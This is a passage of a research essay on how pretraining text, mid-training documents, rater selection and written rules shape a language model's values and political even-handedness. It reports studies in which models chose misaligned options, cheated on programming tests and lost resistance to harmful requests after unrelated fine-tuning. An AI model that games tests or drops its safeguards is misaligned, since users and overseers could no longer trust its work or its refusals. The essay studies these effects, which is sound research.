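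Another test shows that pretraining did have an effect. The researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a given article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts where that article was relevant. A model trained without the comments never cited it, but the model with comments throughout pretraining still cited it, on average 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning.

The two teams disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about aligned AI late in training worked almost as well as including them throughout pretraining. After post-training, models given the documents throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models given a tenth as many in the last 1% of base training. These models were larger than those of Minder and colleagues, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. It may instead be because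 Tice and colleagues had written nearly 3,000 documents for each of the matching questions. Late training may be enough to teach behaviour in situations much like those in the text, while values that should extend to new situations may need an earlier start. Neither team repeated its main runs with different random starting points, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

Minder and colleagues go further and conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because they used only supervised fine-tuning. The claim is also hard to test on political stances, since a web corpus contains speakers on every side. Bhatia and colleagues moved models far towards either side of the abortion debate with suitable preference data.

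These experiments show that pretraining text can cause lasting differences in what a model favours, but they added text designed for that purpose and did not reweight authors. The added documents all push in one direction and cover the situations the researchers care about. Equal author weighting would change the weight of millions of people who disagree with each other and mostly write about other things, so its effect on any one value could be much smaller, or in the wrong direction. Tice and colleagues came closest to reweighting when they filtered out discussion of AI, which gave existing human text a weight of zero. That moved the base model's choices by 14 to 18 points, about half as much as adding documents about aligned AI did. But the filter removed about 9% of the corpus by topic, regardless of who had written it or how much else they wrote.

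### What later training erases

Post-training for current systems often includes long reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which neither team used. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests whether the effects survive it. The company took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, and trained it further on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues. One version used documents about aligned AI, one used documents about misaligned AI, and one skipped this step. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

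The three versions still ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller. The effect largely disappeared on tests that resembled the documents less. In five of seven conversation tests, the version with aligned documents and the version with misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned version did better on one of the other two tests, and the misaligned version did better on the other. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming problems it could solve only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning changed most of the conversation scores more than the choice of documents did.

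This is the best evidence here that post-training can make earlier text irrelevant, because it comes closest to the way developers train commercial models. But it applies to text added late in training. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents and acknowledges that more text, different text or an earlier start might have worked better. Minder and colleagues' results make an earlier start the most interesting of these possibilities, but none of these studies combined an earlier start with long reinforcement learning.

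To test how learning something unrelated affects a finished assistant, Minder and colleagues trained their models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then followed the constitution less well and made riskier choices in the dilemmas, although those with comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. Resistance to harmful requests weakened much more. On one test, such requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and between 20% and 60% of the time after it. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage in every model. By contrast, changing the share of safety examples in the original fine-tuning from 0% to 60% had little effect on the models' values.

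Training data can also weaken a value it has no obvious connection to. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on 3,000 machine-written documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general assistance, such as answering questions and summarising, and another on 5,000 examples of programming. Another language model graded each model's answers to 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. The starting model scored 60.2%. The copy trained on general assistance scored only 35.7%, while the copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, which wasn't a significant change from the starting model.

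An ideal learner shouldn't change its view of animals because of unrelated examples. Either the general examples in some way favoured an assistant that is indifferent to animals, or gradient descent changed the model more than it needed to. Seawell and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They argue that ordinary conversation and moral advice use overlapping parts of a model's internal representation, so training on one disturbs the other, while programming overlaps less with moral advice. The loss also appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data were in English. On 84 questions in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Thai, the starting model scored 38.6%. It scored 22.9% after training on the general examples and 48.6% after training on programming.

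Reinforcement learning weakened the value more than fine-tuning did. The starting model's scores imply an average of about 44% across all 114 questions. The model scored 15.4% after reinforcement learning on general prompts and 30.3% after reinforcement learning on programming. Training on programming therefore preserved the value in fine-tuning but not in reinforcement learning.

The programming examples also raised scores on a broader English test of moral reasoning, from 58.0% to 71.9%, which is odd if they only left the model's values unchanged. Perhaps they taught it to write more thorough answers, which the grading model scored higher. None of the five versions in the study started from a Llama model without the documents about animals, so it is unclear how much of the 35.7% that remained after general fine-tuning came from those documents.

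## At which stage should views be balanced?

Later training sometimes removes a leaning that a model acquired in pretraining and sometimes doesn't, so a developer who wants to balance the model's views can't assume that any one stage determines them. The developer can change four things: the weights on pretraining text, the text used for mid-training, the people who supply examples and ratings for post-training, and the written rules for how the model answers contested questions.

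The voting argument suggests comparing the stages by whether people know that a developer is consulting them and whether outsiders can verify that each person counted equally, because Christiano's case for equal votes depends on equality that everyone can see. A developer also has to consider what knowledge the model loses, how easily anyone can measure and reverse the result, and whom the change reaches.

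| Test | Pretraining weights | Mid-training text | Examples and ratings | Written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do participants know? | No | Yes, if they write for this purpose | Yes | Yes, if the developer asks the public |
| Can outsiders verify equality? | Hardly | Yes, with a register of contributors | Yes, with published rater records | For the votes, but not for the final wording |
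| Knowledge lost | Possibly a lot | Little | Little | Almost none |
| Cost of reversing it | A new pretraining run | New mid-training and post-training | New post-training | New post-training, or only a new prompt |
| Reach | Everything built on the base model | Everything built on the model after this stage | The finished assistant | Products where the developer applies the rules |

### Text that already exists

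Authors in a pretraining corpus don't know that a developer is counting them, and many died before language models existed. Outsiders can't check the count either, because a list of weights by author would have to reveal who wrote what. McMahan and colleagues came closest to verifiable equality, but they had to remove everyone who had written too little, and they treated each Reddit account as one author, though an account may not belong to just one person.

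Measuring how balancing the pretraining text affects a model's views would take at least two pretraining runs, and undoing a change the developer disliked would take another. The best argument for intervening this early is that every assistant built on the base model starts from its weights, including assistants whose makers never think about political balance.

### Stories written for the purpose

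One proposal is to invite perhaps a million members of the public to write stories about how an AI assistant should behave, then add the stories to the mid-training text. A nurse might describe an assistant that helps a family decide whether to continue treatment but doesn't steer them. Consultations usually reduce people's views to a choice between two answers or a one-line principle, but next-token training can use the whole story. The proposal builds on Tice and colleagues' finding that machine-written documents about well-behaved AI changed a model's choices.

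Equal author weighting would work well here. The contributors know what their text is for, they all write about the same subject, and the developer can ask each for the same number of words, so nobody's text needs extra repetition. At 500 tokens each, a million people would produce 500 million tokens. That is 0.03% of the mid-training text for K2-Horizon's largest model, but more than the 340 million tokens of documents in OpenAI's experiment. A register of contributors could stop people from taking part under several names.

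It is less clear what the model would learn. If half the stories show an assistant giving its opinion on abortion and half show one declining to, a model can learn to predict both, and post-training may determine which one users see. The machine-written documents all pushed in one direction, but in OpenAI's experiment their effect largely disappeared on tests that resembled them less. Stories by many different people might generalise better because they are more varied, but the proposal is still a sketch. People who enjoy writing stories may also be unusual, and somebody would have to moderate their submissions.

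### Choosing the raters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested equal weighting of raters more directly in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for training on raters' preferences.) They chose raters by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. From the 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers and their demographic details, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Among the lotteries that satisfy these quotas, their method picks one that gives the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance.

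They then trained models with DPO on the panel's comparisons alone, a scheme they call Hard Panel. If rater i made Nᵢ comparisons and the panel has k members, the loss is

L = (1/k) Σ (1/Nᵢ) Σ ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on one comparison, the inner sum runs over a rater's comparisons and the outer one over the panel. This is the formula for equal author weighting, with raters in place of authors. A second scheme, Soft Panel, keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by their chance of selection, so someone with a 20% chance counts twice as much as someone with a 10% chance.

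To compare the models, they used a list of 75 principles from an earlier consultation of the US public. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed that principle. At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model won 61.8% of the time against a model trained on every comparison in PRISM, and 57.6% of the time against one trained on a US-representative subset that PRISM's creators had marked. The Soft Panel model won only 52.0% of the time against the model trained on every comparison (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

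The large gain from Hard Panel is difficult to attribute to representativeness. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel loss is the average of the Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery could draw, so both schemes have the same demographic target. If that target explained the gain, Soft Panel should have done about as well. Every model trained for the same number of steps, but Hard Panel had only 5,737 comparisons, a tenth of the full set, so its model went through the data about 20 times, compared with twice for Soft Panel. When Sana and colleagues trained the Hard Panel model for fewer steps, it still ranked first, so repetition isn't the whole explanation. However, they drew only one panel, which may have been unusually good by chance.

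Soft Panel's gain of two percentage points is therefore the better estimate of what reweighting achieves. Even this gain combines two changes, because the model trained on everything gave more weight to people who made more comparisons. The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 came from the United Kingdom. Matching each characteristic separately doesn't guarantee the right combinations. A panel could have the correct number of graduates and people over 65 but no graduates over 65.

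As a procedure, sortition does well on the tests of consultation and equality. Raters know they are judging a chatbot, and anyone with the dataset can recompute their weights. But this requires raters' demographic details, which few public preference datasets record.

### Letting the public write rules

The 75 principles came from a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic had been training Claude with a constitution, a list of principles that the company wrote itself, and acknowledged that this gave it an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. With the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, it asked about 1,000 US adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants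 could vote on existing rules or add their own through Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's usual one. To the researchers' knowledge, no one had fine-tuned a language model on collectively chosen principles before. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, fewer than 40 per participant on average, so a typical participant voted on only a small fraction of the statements. Turning the statements into 75 principles required editing, which is harder to check than a count of votes.

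For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each rank four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. It also had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate public support for the Model Spec, because the reasoning model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which may have influenced how it read the rules. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

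Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The company did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. Participants had judged single answers, without considering what might happen if millions of people received similar ones. Reviewers also had to consider these wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule could allow political manipulation on a large scale. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that participants advised OpenAI and did not make the decision.

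*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) made part of this process easier to inspect by publishing about 15,000 criteria, covering 986 prompts, that participants in the same study had rated or written for judging answers. To score an answer, it multiplies the average rating of each criterion the answer meets by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. This is the same kind of compromise as the one for authors, with α at 0.25. The criteria that participants added had only one rater each, so the formula favours those that the researchers supplied.

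A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria for each prompt that don't conflict with each other. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full list includes a criterion for a clear, one-sided stance, while the short version has a criterion for thorough pros and cons. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, so equal participation doesn't ensure that minority views stay in the final rules.

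In a follow-up with 982 people and new answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. As with simulated surveys, average preferences were easier to predict than individual ones.

Developers still decide what to do with all this. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) present *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current constitution, as directly shaping the model's behaviour. It lists lead authors and acknowledges feedback from colleagues and external reviewers. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and reported that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 43% for independent experts. The question wasn't about Claude's rules, but the answers suggest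 that many people would want someone other than the developer to make the final decision.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that 100 randomly selected citizens choose three constitutions for AI models after three months of briefings. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collect enough signatures would submit the candidates. A company would have to adopt one of the three to sell its models to the federal government. One hundred people can deliberate properly, and their votes are easy to audit. But in a simple random draw, a view that half the country holds could easily have 40 or 60 supporters among the 100.

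Using government contracts for this would also give politicians influence over the rules. Fortune (2025) reports that AI companies already face the Trump administration's procurement rules and accusations of political bias that can become serious business risks.

### Rules against taking sides

Developers can also tell a model to avoid taking sides, which makes it less important to count each view's supporters. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that the company rewards Claude in training for answers that fit written traits, such as discussing politics without revealing whether it is liberal or conservative. Anthropic also asks for this behaviour in the system prompt, the instructions that Claude receives before each conversation in the company's own app. It can change these instructions without retraining the model.

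To test the result, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model helped equally well with both requests. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. GPT-5's grades matched Sonnet 4.5's on 92% of a sample. But the Claude models had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training.

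OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded each answer for faults such as expressing a personal political opinion or covering only one side. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Both companies mostly tested US politics and used their own models as graders, but they could repeat such tests after every change. Anthropic now tests for political bias before every launch, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026).

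Even-handedness means treating two positions alike, whether 50% or 5% of people hold the second. Somebody has to decide which questions have two sides worth presenting. This approach suits disagreements about values better than questions of fact.

A rule may also change how a model answers in one product without changing its political leaning. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the research and design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to recommend anyone. When Convovo used the developer interfaces instead and demanded a single name, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%.

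The models searched the web before answering and cited different sources, so pretraining isn't necessarily the cause. OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect how people use ChatGPT, which is true of the forced choice. Requests for voting advice made up only 0.01% of the sample of US conversations with Claude that Financial Express describes, compared with 5.75% for politics, policy and social issues in general. But a leaning could also affect these broader conversations, through what a model searches for or emphasizes. Companies that build on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards for even-handedness, so such rules have limited reach.

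### Is post-training enough?

The case for balancing views in post-training is that developers can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from text those people wrote for other reasons. The model also loses little knowledge this way. Sana and colleagues discarded nine tenths of the ratings, which were opinions about answers, without removing anything from the pretraining corpus.

One reply is that raters can be as unrepresentative as authors. Developers often use convenience samples, meaning whoever is easiest to recruit, and Sana and colleagues note that these overrepresent some groups. A few hundred raters from one contractor could influence a default answer more than millions of authors do, and giving each rater equal weight wouldn't correct a leaning they share. This problem is still easier to fix, because a developer can ask raters about their backgrounds and recruit others,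 but can't change who wrote the web text of past years.

Balanced raters may also fail to produce balanced answers, because reward models can inherit values from pretraining and post-training can amplify the majority view. But Liu and colleagues restored parity in partisan models with supervised fine-tuning. A skewed base model is therefore a reason to choose the post-training method carefully and test the result, but only a weak reason to redo pretraining.

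Open base models are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a small company downloads one and fine-tunes it on conversations about refunds and deliveries. When a customer asks about immigration, the assistant may express each view about as often as the base model does. The original developer's representative raters and carefully written rules never affected that base model. The company could start from the finished assistant instead, if the developer releases it, but further training can weaken what the assistant learned, as Seawell and colleagues found with compassion for animals.

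### Capping the largest authors

A developer could limit the influence of the most prolific authors or sources in pretraining and settle the model's views later. With a cap of C documents, an author who wrote n documents gets a weight of min(n, C). The cap affects only authors who wrote more than C documents, so most authors keep their usual weight.

The earlier corpus, in which 10 authors wrote 10,000 documents each and 1,000 authors wrote 10 each, shows how much this can save. The table assumes that the developer samples the prolific authors' documents less often, deletes none of them, and keeps the total amount of training the same. The last column shows how much less often the model trains on a fact that appears only in the prolific authors' documents.

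| Cap per author | Ten prolific authors' share | Effective documents | Reduction in training on their facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91% | 110,000 | none |
| 5,000 | 83% | 103,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 50% | 36,000 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 9% | 12,000 | 10 times |
| 10 (equal weighting) | 1% | 10,200 | 92 times |

A cap of 1,000 reduces the ten authors from nine tenths of the text to half, yet the model still trains on their facts more than half as often as before. In a real corpus, the cap could cause much less extra repetition of short posts. If the authors above the cap wrote 5% of the text, even removing all of it would raise everyone else's share by only about 5%.

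Capping also requires less information about who wrote what, since the developer only has to identify very large contributors. Those contributors could still avoid the cap by using several names. A cap on sources needs more care than a cap on people, because an encyclopedia or a medical archive may be large for good reasons. Applying the source cap only to forums, comments and opinion pages would protect most of the factual text.

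A cap on extreme authors can stop one campaigner or company from dominating a subject, but it can't balance two camps. In the corpus where group A wrote 90% of the text, suppose each member of A wrote nine times as much as each member of B, but nobody wrote an extraordinary amount. The cap would leave the default probability of "yes" at 0.74. Any further balancing would have to come from raters or rules, and at that stage a developer can ask people about the question itself.

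### Facts that would change the choice

Equal author weighting in pretraining would be much more attractive if its effect on default answers survived long reinforcement learning, balanced fine-tuning couldn't reproduce that effect, and the model kept most of its knowledge. A cap would be the better choice if a handful of authors or sites supplied most of the text on contested questions, but it would achieve little if the imbalance came from thousands of ordinary contributors.

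Community stories would deserve a large trial if a few thousand of them changed a model's behaviour in situations they don't describe, and if the change lasted through the rest of training. To test sortition, researchers need to draw several panels from the same lottery and have people judge the results. Representative raters are worth paying for if the panels move a model in the same direction. If the panels differ from each other as much as they do from the full pool, the 61.8% result was mostly luck.

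Written rules are the easiest option to change. This matters because many grant teams found that public views changed often, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Written rules would be enough on their own if models followed them under pressure and in other companies' products, but the Convovo results give some reason to doubt that models do.

Researchers could test the role of pretraining by training three small models on the same corpus, one with volume weights, one with a cap and one with equal author weights. All three would then go through identical post-training, including long reinforcement learning, before answering the same contested questions. If their answers matched, a developer could leave the author weights unchanged and spend the money on raters. If their answers still differed, researchers would fine-tune each model on balanced examples and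 check whether the differences disappeared.
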